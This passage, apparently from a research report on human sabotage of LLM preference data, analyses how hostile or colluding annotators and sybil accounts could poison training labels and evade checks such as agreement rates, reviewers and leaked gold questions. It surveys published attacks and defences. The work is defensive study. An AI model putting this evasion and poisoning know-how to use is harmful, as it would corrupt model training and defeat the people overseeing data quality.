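Overlapping labels can also identify the person responsible. Suppose honest annotators agree with a second opinion at a rate $a$, and a hostile one reverses a share $f$ of their own verdicts at random. Each reversal turns an agreement into a disagreement, or the other way round, so the hostile annotator's agreement rate drops by $f(2a-1)$. With $a = 0.73$ and $f = 0.05$, the drop is 2.3 points. Chance alone makes a rate measured on $n$ items vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The drop reaches three standard deviations when

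$$n=\frac{9\,a(1-a)}{f^2(2a-1)^2}.$$

The table gives the approximate number of overlapping items this requires.

| Honest agreement rate | Flips 5% of labels | Flips 20% | Flips 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 12,400 | 780 | 124 |
| 73% | 3,350 | 210 | 34 |
| 90% | 510 | 32 | 5 |

Even with that many items, the hostile annotator has only a 50% chance of scoring below the three-deviation line. Raising the chance of detection to about 98% takes nearly three times as many items. The line would also wrongly flag about 13 honest people on a project with ten thousand contractors.

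OpenAI's summarization project drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. An annotator would have needed to submit between 17,000 and 33,500 labels to accumulate 3,350 overlaps. Someone who flipped half their labels would have stood out after 170 to 340 labels. Simpler questions require fewer overlaps. At the agreement rates in *Safe RLHF*, detecting a 5% flip rate would take about 15,700 overlaps with one overall question and 5,300 with a question about helpfulness alone.

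These calculations assume that all honest annotators have the same agreement rate, but their rates differ. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement with researchers ranging from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A skilled annotator who would normally score 78% but flips 5% of labels still scores 75%, which is above average. Agreement rate alone would not reveal this person, however many overlapping labels were collected.

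Checking agreement separately by topic works much better against a partisan. If the annotator flips every label on one topic, their agreement on it falls from 73% to 27%, which a developer could detect with about nine overlapping items. If the topic makes up 5% of the annotator's work, it takes 900 to 1,800 labels to collect nine overlaps. The developer would still have to read the annotator's work, since a sincere dissenter would score just as low.

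A developer could also compare an annotator's labels with a reward model's predictions instead of a second annotator's labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the fifth group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for groups it had trained on. They did this to test whether the model generalized to new people, but the same method could check individuals. Every label could then be checked, and an annotator who flipped 5% of labels would be detectable after about 5,000 labels. The method would be weakest on narrow topics, where the model has seen few examples.

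### What a reviewer tier adds

A reviewer who judges whether a verdict is defensible raises fewer false alarms than a second annotator, who can only agree or disagree with it. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of honest verdicts and half of the reversed ones. A 5% flip rate would then become detectable after about 840 reviewed items, instead of the 3,350 needed with a second annotator. If the attacker reverses only close calls, and reviewers reject just 15% of those, detection would take about 17,000 items.

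How much reviewers catch also depends on their instructions. Meta's reviewers for Llama 2 approved work that fit the conversation, followed the prompt, had no language errors and avoided forbidden content. Meta told annotators to write truthful answers, but truth was not among the listed conditions for approval. The conditions also suit written answers better than comparisons, since none covers whether the annotator preferred the better answer. Truth is harder to check in specialist work, because the reviewer may know less than the annotator.

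Developers seldom publish what share of the work their reviewers check. If reviewers check a random 10% of labels and correct 90% of the false ones among them, 91% of all false labels still reach the training set. Sampled review therefore protects the data mainly by identifying annotators whose other work the developer can then discard.

Reviewers can be hostile too, and the harm they can do depends on whether they can edit answers or only reject them. Llama 2 reviewers could edit answers as well as approve or reject them. If 5% of reviewers are hostile and can rewrite answers, they control 5% of the reviewed items, the same share that 5% of annotators would control without review. If reviewers can only reject, a false label gets through only when the reviewer is hostile or misses it. With 5% of each group hostile, a hostile reviewer checks a hostile annotator's work on 0.25% of items. A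 hostile reviewer could still discard good work, but could not write anything into the data. Promoting annotators to reviewers based on their agreement scores offers little protection, because someone who flips 5% of labels may have an excellent score.

Paying reviewers by the item can weaken review further. Llama 2's reviewers had to write feedback when they rejected an answer but not when they approved one. Under that rule, reviewers paid by the item would earn less for their time by rejecting answers. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from workers paid by the hour, but workers paid by the task were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

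Developers could tie pay to quality instead. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, and calculates how far each falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe quality perfectly. Quadrupling the number of checked samples cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half under the pass-or-fail bonus. The paper models annotators who save effort by answering at random, so its results offer little evidence about saboteurs, who may be happy to give up a bonus to change the LLM.

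Using the same vendor for both annotators and evaluators creates another weakness. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used labelers from Scale AI for both jobs and called this "perilous", because a model can learn its labelers' quirks and then score well with the same people. InstructGPT's second group of labelers had produced none of the training data, but it came from the same vendors, so it was not an independent check on those vendors.

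### What the checks cost

The table compares the checks on the assumption that a review or a gold question costs as much as an ordinary label, each shared question goes to two people, honest annotators pass 95% of the gold questions, and reviewers reject 5% of honest verdicts and half of the reversed ones. The middle column gives the number of tasks a developer pays for per usable comparison. The last column gives the number of labels an annotator submits before a 5% flip rate reaches three standard deviations.

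| Check | Tasks paid for per usable comparison | Labels before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions, 5% of tasks | 1.05 | 4,200 |
| Shared questions, 15% of tasks | 1.08 | 22,000 |
| Review of 10% of labels | 1.11 | 8,400 |
| Review of every label | 2.11 | 840 |
| Two labels each, a third if they disagree | 2.27 | 3,350 |
| Three labels each | 3.00 | 3,350 or fewer |

In a three-label panel, the third label matters only when the first two disagree, so buying it only then gives the same verdicts for about a quarter less money. Redundancy is still an expensive way to get correct labels. At the accuracy Stiennon and colleagues measured, a developer pays for 1.4 labels per correct verdict with one label per item, about 3 with a tie-breaker, and 3.9 with three labels on every item.

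Gold questions are the cheapest check, though the table leaves out the cost of writing them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference tasks often have no true answer. Gold questions therefore have to cover clear cases, and a partisan can pass those by answering honestly.

Badly chosen gold questions can be even easier to pass. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a data set in which ten of every 50 items serve as anchors, and annotators pass if they mark more than 95% of the anchors as inappropriate. An annotator who marked everything as inappropriate would get a perfect score. The same project assigns two native speakers to each language and brings in a third when they disagree, which would expose such an annotator. But it discards and replaces items when the disagreement can't be resolved, so a stubborn annotator could keep some items out of the data.

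Errors in a gold set can also spread to other labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used language models to label comparisons, giving them the human annotators' guideline and examples retrieved from a gold set. A false example could influence the label of every comparison for which the software retrieves it.

The table is calculated for flips spread over all topics. If a developer can guess which topic a partisan would target, it can concentrate the overlap there. Labeling every comparison twice, with a tie-breaker, on a topic that makes up 5% of the work raises the workload to about 1.06 tasks per comparison. An annotator who reversed every verdict on that topic would then stand out after about 180 labels.

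## What can be proved about colluding annotators and sybil accounts

The detection times in the previous section assume that a hostile annotator works alone and so disagrees with colleagues. Hostile annotators who collude agree with one another. One person can get the same effect by running several accounts that the platform treats as different people (sybil accounts).

### Five honest annotators and six accounts

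Suppose five honest annotators and six accounts run by one person all judge the same 1,000 comparisons. Each honest annotator is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. The six accounts always choose the worse answer, so a majority vote gets every comparison wrong.

Dawid–Skene gives the same wrong answers if it starts from the majority vote. The six accounts match the majority every time, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. The honest annotators match the majority only 20% of the time, so it reverses their votes, and another round of estimation gives the same result.

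The data fit two explanations equally well. The true one is that the honest annotators are right 80% of the time and the six accounts never are, while the false one is that the honest annotators are right 20% of the time and the six accounts always are. The usual assumption that annotators are better than chance on average leads to the false explanation, because it gives an average accuracy of 64%, compared with 36% under the true one.

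A few gold questions would expose this attacker, since all six accounts would score zero. A more careful attacker would answer 980 comparisons correctly and choose the worse answer on the other 20. The six accounts would still win every vote, and their estimated accuracy would again be 100%, compared with about 79% for the honest annotators. The final labels would be 98% correct, compared with 94% if the five honest annotators had voted alone, so the attack would improve the data by most measures. Fifty gold questions drawn at random from the 1,000 comparisons would include none of the 20 targets about 35% of the time. An account that got one gold question wrong would still score 98%.

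Two such accounts would be enough under Dawid–Skene, because the method treats their identical false labels as independent evidence. An accuracy of 98% gives each a weight of 3.9, or 7.8 together, while the five honest annotators have a combined weight of 6.9. The two accounts would therefore determine the labels of the 20 targets even if all the honest annotators voted against them.

### Why the answers alone are not enough

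No algorithm can reliably correct for colluding annotators from the answers alone if fewer than half of the annotators are honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. The attacker creates a group of accounts that rate as the honest annotators do, but with the items shuffled, so that each item gets the rating meant for another. Both groups look equally consistent, so no one can tell from the records which one is honest.

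The developer therefore has to either assume that most annotators are honest or get some answers from a trusted person. Nearly all published guarantees rely on one of the two.

### Guarantees that assume an honest majority

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) penalize annotators for disagreements. On each disputed task, each side receives one penalty point, split equally among the annotators on that side. An annotator's score is their average penalty over their disputed tasks, and a high score suggests that the annotator is unreliable. This works while attackers are outnumbered. If the five honest annotators in the example never made mistakes, each would score 1/5 and each of the six lying accounts would score 1/6, so a developer who removed the five highest scorers would remove every honest annotator.

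A second version gives each side's whole point to one person, spreading the points as evenly as possible, and scores each person by their total instead of their average. This exposes an attacker who uses a few accounts to label many comparisons. Suppose 100 honest annotators judge ten comparisons each, giving each of 200 comparisons five honest votes, and six accounts lie on all 200. The honest annotators share 200 points, about two each, while the six accounts get about 33 each. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the same 1,200 lies over 100 accounts, which lowers their scores to about two each.

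For the second version, Jagabathula and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of tasks that colluders can corrupt, assuming that each honest annotator either knows the answer or guesses at random. They also prove that a group of colluders can make itself indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest annotators, so some damage is unavoidable. The amount of damage depends on which annotators labeled which tasks. In preference data, the most exposed comparisons are those that only a few honest annotators have judged.

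Removing up to ten flagged annotators from each of five real data sets improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average. Nobody had planted attackers in these data, so this is evidence about odd or careless annotators rather than coordinated ones.

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, estimate each honest annotator's accuracy from how often pairs of annotators agree. For a two-way choice, an annotator with accuracy $p$ has skill $s = 2p-1$, and two honest annotators agree at a rate of $(1+s_1s_2)/2$. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 give skills of 0.6 and 0.8 and an agreement rate of 74%. An annotator's agreement with each person who shares their tasks therefore gives a separate estimate of that annotator's skill. At every step, the algorithm discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest estimates, where $F$ is the largest number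 of attackers with whom any annotator shares tasks.

If the developer assigns tasks at random to $n$ annotators, the method tolerates a share of attackers of up to about

$$\frac{1}{2\ln\ln n}.$$

This share shrinks toward zero as the pool grows, but very slowly. It is about 22% for 10,000 annotators and still 16% for ten billion. If 15% of a pool of 10,000 were hostile, each annotator would have to share many tasks with about 28 others, and somewhat more to allow for bad luck in the assignment. These numbers are rough because the theorem holds exactly only as the pool grows without limit.

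In tests on 17 public data sets with planted attackers, the method outperformed twelve alternatives on 16. It failed on the remaining data set because the ordinary annotators were unreliable. The attackers did the most damage when they were wrong more than half the time, coordinated closely and shared tasks with many other annotators. A hostile member of the small group that produced most of Anthropic's data could have held such a position. Capping each person's share of the work would prevent this.

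Other results hold against more attackers but need more labels. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, by Kleindessner and Awasthi, gives a guarantee that holds even when almost half of the annotators collude perfectly. According to Ma and Olshevsky, that guarantee requires annotators to label most or all of the same tasks, which few developers would pay for.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) analyzes a rule that needs no record of past answers. If a panel has at most $k$ attackers, the rule drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and averages the rest. With seven votes split 5–2 and $k=1$, this leaves 4–1, or 80% support for the leading answer. The paper proves that no other rule has a better worst case, measured by absolute error, as long as the honest members are equally accurate and the share of attackers stays below a limit. The loss depends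 on the share of attackers, not the panel's size, so a bigger panel doesn't help if the attacker adds accounts in proportion.

### Guarantees that start from a trusted person

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) studies readers who rate online comments as acceptable or abusive. Its algorithm first splits the comments into two groups according to which ones readers tend to rate alike. It then uses one trusted reader, who only has to be right more than half the time, to decide which group is acceptable. At 95% confidence, the proof requires about 100 ratings from a trusted reader who is right 80% of the time, or about 900 from one who is right 60% of the time.

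One trusted annotator would defeat the six accounts that always lie, because the algorithm would sort the comparisons correctly and the trusted annotator's answers would show whether its labels were reversed. But the same annotator would not stop the accounts that lie on only 20 comparisons, because the algorithm's answers would match the trusted annotator's on most of the others.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that their method withstands a very small share of colluders. If honest annotators are right 80% of the time, the error bound rises by about 17 percentage points for each colluder per 100 honest annotators. They also analyze colluders who rate honestly to earn trust and then attack a single item. Here the algorithm limits how much weight anyone can earn. If it estimates everyone's accuracy to within one percentage point, the proof can cover about five colluders per 100 honest annotators.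 But the proof relies on many honest votes on the item under attack. With five honest votes and no colluders, the bound on the chance of error is 74%, which is useless to a team that labels each comparison three or five times.

The guarantees also require very large pools of annotators. If the theorem's unspecified constant is set to 1, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% takes about 2.6 million annotators with 80% accuracy, although simulations gave good results with far fewer.

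Steinhardt and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even when honest annotators are a minority and all the others collude and know how the honest ones behave. Their algorithm looks for large groups of annotators with similar tastes. If at least a share $\alpha$ of annotators is honest, there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size, so a manager can rate a random sample of items to find out which group chose good ones. The algorithm then selects a set of items whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best possible set of the same size. If $\beta$ is the share of items to be selected, each annotator must supply $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$ ratings and the manager $\ln(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)/(\beta\epsilon^2)$, up to constants, regardless of the number of annotators.

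To apply this to comparisons, let the items to select be those in which the first answer is better, which makes $\beta$ about one half. With five honest annotators in eleven, a tolerance of 0.1 and the constants set to 1, the manager checks about 760 comparisons, which is practical, but each annotator has to judge about 213,000. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that annotators need to judge far fewer, and the formula they hope for gives about 170 each. Their guarantee still does not rule out the targeted attack, because 20 wrong comparisons in a set of 500 lower average quality by 0.04, well within the tolerance.

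In their procedure, the manager rates items after the annotators have finished, so attackers cannot adapt to the manager's answers. A developer that waits until delivery to choose which items to check gets the same protection against a vendor that might otherwise leak the gold questions.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) also looks for groups, but in the table of agreement rates between annotators. Honest annotators' agreement rates follow a pattern that a few numbers can describe. The method separates annotators who fit that pattern from those who don't, then uses one trusted annotator or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. For two-way comparisons it needs at least five honest annotators with distinct error patterns, though in principle attackers could outnumber them many times over.

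Traganitis and Giannakis tested a method for finding colluding annotators on simulated data with 60 annotators, 5,000 items and three possible answers. The method easily found attackers who gave the same wrong answer on chosen items and correct answers on the rest. When attackers imitated honest annotators' mistakes and corrupted only a small share of items, it put everyone in one group and found no attackers. These results are experimental, and the researchers left the theory to future work.

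### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction bases each annotator's pay on how their answers relate to other people's, with the aim of making honesty the most profitable choice. The simplest version pays each of two annotators a dollar whenever they agree. Two honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time, so they each earn an average of 68 cents per comparison. If everyone always picks the first answer, they each earn a dollar per comparison without reading anything.

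A better payment rule takes the rate at which two annotators' answers match on shared tasks and subtracts the rate at which they match on unrelated tasks. Always picking the first answer then earns nothing, while honest work earns 68 − 50 = 18 cents. But colluders, or one person with several sybil accounts, can still choose answers by a feature that varies from task to task and has little to do with quality, such as which answer is longer. Their answers then match on every shared task and about half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 100 − 50 = 50 cents.

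Random pairing limits the profit from collusion. Colluders who choose by answer length earn 50 cents when paired with each other and about nothing when paired with honest annotators, if length is unrelated to quality. Honest annotators also earn about nothing when paired with colluders, so collusion pays better than honest work once colluders exceed about 26% of the pool. Paying some annotators for agreement with a trusted person instead of a peer would raise that threshold.

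These schemes don't deter someone who cares more about changing the model than about pay. Steinhardt and colleagues note that many of them assume annotators maximize their payoff. Guo and Kong mention newer schemes for crowds that mix self-interested annotators with hostile ones. These aim to keep the self-interested annotators truthful, but the developer still has to deal with false answers from the hostile ones.

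### Limiting what extra accounts can do

The developer can make extra accounts expensive for an attacker. Defenses for social networks often use data on who trusts whom, but Jagabathula and colleagues note that labeling platforms have no such data. They expect payment to help instead, because an attacker would have to forge credit cards or bank accounts. An attacker could avoid the forgery by renting accounts from real people, and the wages any account earns offset part of its cost. Controlling a fifth of a pool takes 250 accounts if it has 1,000 honest annotators, but only ten in a specialist pool with 40.

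Random assignment makes it harder for colluding accounts to label the same task. Suppose 600 annotators, six of them sybil accounts, split 10,000 comparisons equally, with three votes on each. Under random assignment, the sybils hold a majority on about 2.5 comparisons on average. If annotators can choose their tasks, the six accounts can pair up and control the majority on 150. Random assignment helps less when each comparison gets only one label, because every false label counts. The six accounts still supply 1% of the labels, though under random assignment they can't concentrate on one topic.

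Clustering looks for accounts that answer alike. Two honest annotators who agree 68% of the time have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of giving identical answers on 20 shared comparisons. In a pool of 600, about 80 pairs would still match by chance, so a developer needs about 40 shared comparisons to identify copies with confidence. Under random assignment, two annotators in the example above share only 0.17 comparisons on average, so the developer would have to give everyone a common set.

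An attacker can avoid detection by clustering if the accounts answer independently on everything except the targets. If each account is right 80% of the time and all of them coordinate on 2% of comparisons, two accounts agree 68.6% of the time instead of 68%. That difference would reach three standard deviations after about 48,000 shared comparisons. Clustering can also flag honest people who share a background or a taste for short answers.

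Trusted checks work better when the developer knows which topic to check. If the 20 targets from the first example all fell within a topic of 50 comparisons, ten random checks on that topic would find at least one wrong label more than 99% of the time.

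## Experiments that attack annotation quality control

Theorems about colluding annotators describe worst cases, and many apply only to very large pools. Several research teams have tested attacks on smaller data sets. They usually take real workers' answers from a crowdsourcing site, add simulated hostile workers, and count how many of the combined answers change. Most of the tasks are simpler than comparing two chatbot replies, and most have a right answer.

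### Attackers who protect their reputation

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack on Dawid–Skene. Their simulated attacker knows the method and every honest worker's answers, and controls a few accounts. The attacker chooses the accounts' labels to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{m}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{x}_m\neq\hat{x}^{\,0}_m\right]+\lambda\sum_{k}(\alpha_k+\beta_k)$$

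The first part counts the items whose estimated answer changes, where $\hat{x}^{\,0}_m$ is the estimate without the hostile labels and $\hat{x}_m$ the estimate with them. The second part adds up the accuracies that Dawid–Skene assigns to the hostile accounts. Each account has two, one for each possible true answer. Miao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so with two accounts the second part cannot exceed 4. Reputation therefore matters mainly because an account that Dawid–Skene trusts can change more answers. The accounts agree with honest workers on items whose answers they could not change and lie where the vote is close.

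The experiments used three datasets of binary judgments, in which workers had decided whether a photographed smile was genuine, whether two listings described the same product, or whether a tweet about a company was positive. Each hostile account labeled as many items as the average honest worker.

| Task | Items | Honest workers | Labels per item | Estimates changed with 27% of workers hostile |
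|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | nearly 50% |
| Product pairs | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | no more than about 30% |
| Tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | no more than about 2% |

The attacks did the least damage to the tweets, which had the most labels per item. But they did more damage to the smiles than to the product pairs, even though the smiles had more labels per item. This is probably because smiles are hard to judge, as Whitehill and colleagues found. Annotators who compare chatbot replies also disagree often, so preference data may be more like the smiles than the tweets.

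Two hostile workers who each labeled 250 photographs of smiles changed the estimates for more than 10% of all the photographs, or at least one estimate for every 2.4 labels. Accounts that always contradicted the estimated answer did far less damage, because Dawid–Skene gave them very low accuracies. Accounts that clicked at random got estimated accuracies of around 0.5. The disguised accounts scored high compared with honest workers, so a developer looking for low scores would have missed them.

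An ordinary annotator never sees colleagues' answers, so the full-knowledge results apply better to someone inside the vendor. Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled 3% of the workers and knew the honest answers for only some of the items, from 30% upward. This attacker still did more damage than either crude strategy, though less than one who knew all the honest answers.

The percentages overstate the harm somewhat because they measure the change from the earlier estimates, so correcting a wrong estimate counts as a successful attack. In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) criticized this measure and used accuracy against the correct answers instead.

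### Which methods held up

Tahmasebian and colleagues tested eight methods of combining workers' answers, using the same product pairs and tweets as well as synthetic data. The methods included majority voting, Dawid–Skene, the two penalty schemes of Jagabathula and colleagues, and LAA-S, a neural network that labels each task from all the answers to it without scoring individual workers. Hostile workers made up as much as 60% of the pool.

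In the simplest attack, hostile workers didn't know other people's answers and always gave the wrong answer. Dawid–Skene resisted this best, but its accuracy fell to zero when between 40% and 50% of workers were hostile. Honest workers in these data were right about 79% of the time, so a pool with more than 37% attackers is wrong more often than right. Dawid–Skene then treats the honest workers as the liars, as it did with the six accounts in the previous section.

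This attack assumes more skill than real saboteurs are likely to have, because an attacker must know the right answer to be wrong every time. Someone with an honest worker's ability who reversed every judgment would be wrong only 79% of the time, and the pool's average accuracy would stay above 50% until attackers made up half of the pool.

Tahmasebian and colleagues varied how often hostile workers answered correctly. Against majority voting, correct answers only helped the developer. Against methods that estimate workers' reliability, occasional correct answers strengthened the attack by lowering the accuracy of the results, but frequent correct answers raised accuracy again. The most damaging rate of correct answers varied so much between methods and settings that a real attacker might struggle to find it.

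Dawid–Skene did much worse when hostile workers lied only about chosen items, either 20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets. Adding attackers raised overall accuracy, because they answered the other items correctly, but lowered accuracy on the targets. Dawid–Skene and BCC, a Bayesian version of it, lost the most accuracy on the targets, and LAA-S and the penalty scheme that averages each worker's penalties lost the least. These results agree with the calculation in the previous section, where accounts that were right 98% of the time decided every item they targeted.

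When attackers who knew the method and everyone's answers attacked every item, they did more damage to all eight methods and needed far fewer hostile workers to reduce accuracy to zero. LAA-S did slightly better than the others. When these attackers chose specific items, they targeted 1% of the product pairs and 0.5% of the tweets, or five tweets. The researchers consider this much knowledge unrealistic for most crowdsourcing, though a vendor's employee could have it.

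LAA-S came first in three of the four kinds of attack and second to Dawid–Skene in the fourth. The rankings below first place are less dependable, because the paper's summary ranks BCC second against the simple targeted attack, while its detailed results put BCC among the most vulnerable methods. LAA-S does not score workers, so developers cannot use it to identify whom to investigate.

Collecting more answers per item made the methods more robust when 20% of the workers were hostile. The number of items each worker labeled made no significant difference.

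### Varying the share of attackers

Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated the whole experiment, including the honest workers. Their pool had 40 ordinary workers, who were right 60% of the time on average, and five experts, who were right 85% of the time. They added up to 40 adversaries, who were right 15% of the time and did not coordinate or know each other's answers. The two best methods estimated each worker's accuracy from past answers and asked more workers until confidence in the answer reached 90%. The accuracy of these methods held until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool.

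At that point the pool contains about 24 adversaries and has an average accuracy of only 46%. The experts are probably why the methods still worked. They were identified to the system, which could buy their answers at five times the usual price whenever the crowd's answers left the result uncertain. These simulated experts play the role of the trusted annotator that several of the theorems require. The results also varied more from run to run as adversaries joined.

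Weighted majority voting, which weighted each worker by how often they had agreed with earlier results, did worst. It fell below plain majority voting once about 30% of the pool was adversarial. Weights of this kind range from 0 to 1, so they can never reverse an adversary's vote. Adversaries probably also gained weight whenever they had swayed an earlier result.

Adversaries who coordinate need far fewer accounts. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) added colluders to four sets of real answers. For each question, the colluders all submitted the same randomly chosen answer, so they needed no knowledge of the honest answers. Each colluder answered every question, and the researchers kept adding colluders until they supplied half of all labels.

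| Task | Questions | Honest workers | Labels per question | Colluders needed to supply half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 164 | 10 | 10 |
| Which event came first? | 462 | 76 | 10 | 10 |
| Which meaning does a word have? | 177 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 500 | 143 | 20 | 20 |

Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and GLAD all lost accuracy on all four datasets as colluders joined. In the first dataset, ten colluders are only 6% of the accounts. Dawid–Skene and GLAD coped well with spammers who each clicked at random, so the damage seems to have come from the colluders giving identical answers rather than wrong ones.

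Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by dividing the weight of each answer by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that question, so a worker who answers every question gets the lowest weight. In the first set, the average honest worker answered about 49 of the 800 questions, or 6%. If the probabilities were exact, that worker's answers would each count about 16 times as much as a colluder's. The colluders could avoid the lower weight by answering only 49 questions each, but they would then need about 164 accounts instead of ten to supply half the labels.

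The correction also changes the results when nobody is colluding. With two labels per question, it raised Dawid–Skene's accuracy on the first set from 75.7% to 79.8%, because the busiest workers there tended to be less accurate. On the word-meaning and sentiment sets, it made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. A developer like Anthropic, whose busiest workers were also the ones its researchers knew best, might lose good data by using the correction.

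These experiments used small pools of workers, which makes the percentages look easier to reach than they are. In the smile experiment, 3% of the workers was two people, but on a project with ten thousand contractors it would be 300. Also, when a question has no right answer, accuracy can't be used to tell a good method from a bad one.

### Attacks on numerical ratings

Some feedback consists of ratings, such as the scores from one to seven in Project Lily. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on two methods that average ratings and give more weight to workers who seem reliable. In one data set, 38 workers scored the strength of an emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers added four hostile workers, about 10% of the pool, and chose 60 texts to distort. The attacker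 knew the method and all the honest ratings, and kept each false rating within the range of the honest ones so that it would not stand out.

The attack raised the mean squared error to 93.69 under a method called CRH. The typical shift was the square root of this, about 9.7 points on a scale 200 points wide. As in the experiments by Miao and colleagues, the shift is measured from the estimate before the attack, not from the truth.

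A shift of 9.7 points is still large, since only one hostile rating joined the ten honest ones on each text. If all eleven had equal weight, the hostile rating would have to be about 106 points from the honest average to move it that far. With twice the weight of an honest rating, it would need to be only 58 points away. The weights in CRH can give the attacker this kind of help:

$$w_u=\ln\frac{\text{total squared error of all workers}}{\text{total squared error of worker }u}$$

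The formula adds up each worker's errors without dividing by the number of ratings, so a worker who has rated few texts looks reliable. The average honest worker rated 184 texts. Four hostile workers who shared 60 texts would rate 15 each, and their squared error per rating could be 12 times as large as an honest worker's before their weight fell to the same level. Averaging the errors would remove this advantage but would not stop the attack altogether, because the second method that Fang and colleagues attacked, the Gaussian truth model, does average them and was also vulnerable.

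Fang and colleagues proposed two defenses. The first, median of weighted averages, sorts the ratings of an item from lowest to highest, splits them into four or five groups, computes a weighted average for each group and takes the median. Extreme ratings end up in the outer groups, which the median leaves out. This defense works much like the rule that Guo and Kong analyzed, which drops the highest and lowest reports. The second defense removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most, then recomputes everything from the remaining ratings.

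Both defenses reduced the error in all three data sets. Removing influential workers reduced it more, but the comparison is not quite fair because that defense requires knowing how many attackers there are. A developer would rarely know that, and guessing too high would remove honest people with unusual views. The other defense doesn't require this number. When 30% of the workers were hostile in a set of temperature forecasts, it left a squared error of 14.57, a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees.

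### When gold questions leak

Writing gold questions is expensive, so developers keep the set small and show each one to many annotators, while an ordinary task goes to only a few. Annotators who compare the questions they were shown can notice which ones keep coming back. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, modeled a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions. Once 50 colluding workers had taken part, the next worker would recognize a gold question more than 99.9% of the time.

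They then replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers had sorted political sentences by topic. They assumed that all the workers colluded and spent time only on questions that looked like gold. The first job had 336 workers and 29,594 judgments. With fewer gold questions or fewer judgments per task than in the original job, workers could finish in about a fifth of the time by ignoring roughly eight questions in ten, and their scores on the gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark. In the second job, with 230 workers and 76,183 judgments, the time fell by about half and the scores by about 4%.

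The attack depends on how many people take part. If only 10% of the workers had colluded, they would have saved almost no time. A vendor's employee who leaked the gold set would not face this limit.

Checco and colleagues also ran a live experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, who sorted product reviews by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group worked normally, one saw every gold question flagged, and one saw unreliable flags. Workers with perfect flags answered 87.3% of questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the normal group. They spent more time on the flagged questions but no more time overall. Workers with unreliable flags did no better or worse than the normal group.

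Accuracy on the ordinary questions also rose with perfect flags, from 66% to 89%, although the difference was statistically significant only after the first three pages. The researchers suggest that knowing where the tests were may have reduced stress. The normal group may also have been unusually weak, since workers in an earlier trial averaged about 90% on the same kind of ordinary question without flags.

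These were ordinary workers trying to get paid, using a tool the employer openly supplied. A saboteur would use the same information to answer the gold questions correctly and mislabel other items. In the earlier cost comparison, it took about 4,200 labels for gold questions to expose an annotator who flipped 5% of labels. They would never expose that annotator if the annotator knew which questions were gold.

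The researchers simulated three countermeasures:

- Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% slowed the leak, but they estimated that it would add 54% to the cost of the job.
- Collecting more judgments on each ordinary task made gold questions less conspicuous. It had a limited effect and also costs money.
- Showing the least-used gold question first made no significant difference to accuracy or time.

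They also discussed measures they did not test. One was to keep the same workers for longer, so that fewer new people take the entry quiz, which uses up gold questions. This conflicts with capping each person's share of the work, which limits the harm one hostile annotator can do. Another was to flag people who answer too fast, but a colluder could get around that by working on several tasks at once, and it would also flag honest people who work quickly.

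Checco and colleagues considered it ideal to use gold questions that never repeat, though designing them takes work. A developer could make new ones for preference data by damaging a good reply in an obvious way, for instance by deleting half of it. Workers would then have no repeated questions to recognize, but a partisan could still pass by answering the gold questions honestly.

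## How much control each type of annotation task gives a hostile annotator

The effect of false feedback on the finished model depends partly on the type of task. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit of information, a rating from one to seven carries up to 2.8 bits, and a written answer of 200 words carries hundreds. Bits measure how many different things an annotator could submit, not how much harm each would do.

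Voting also limits an annotator to favoring text that someone else, usually the model, has already written. An annotator who wants a chatbot to praise a soft drink has nothing to vote for until an answer mentions the drink.

### Votes between two given answers

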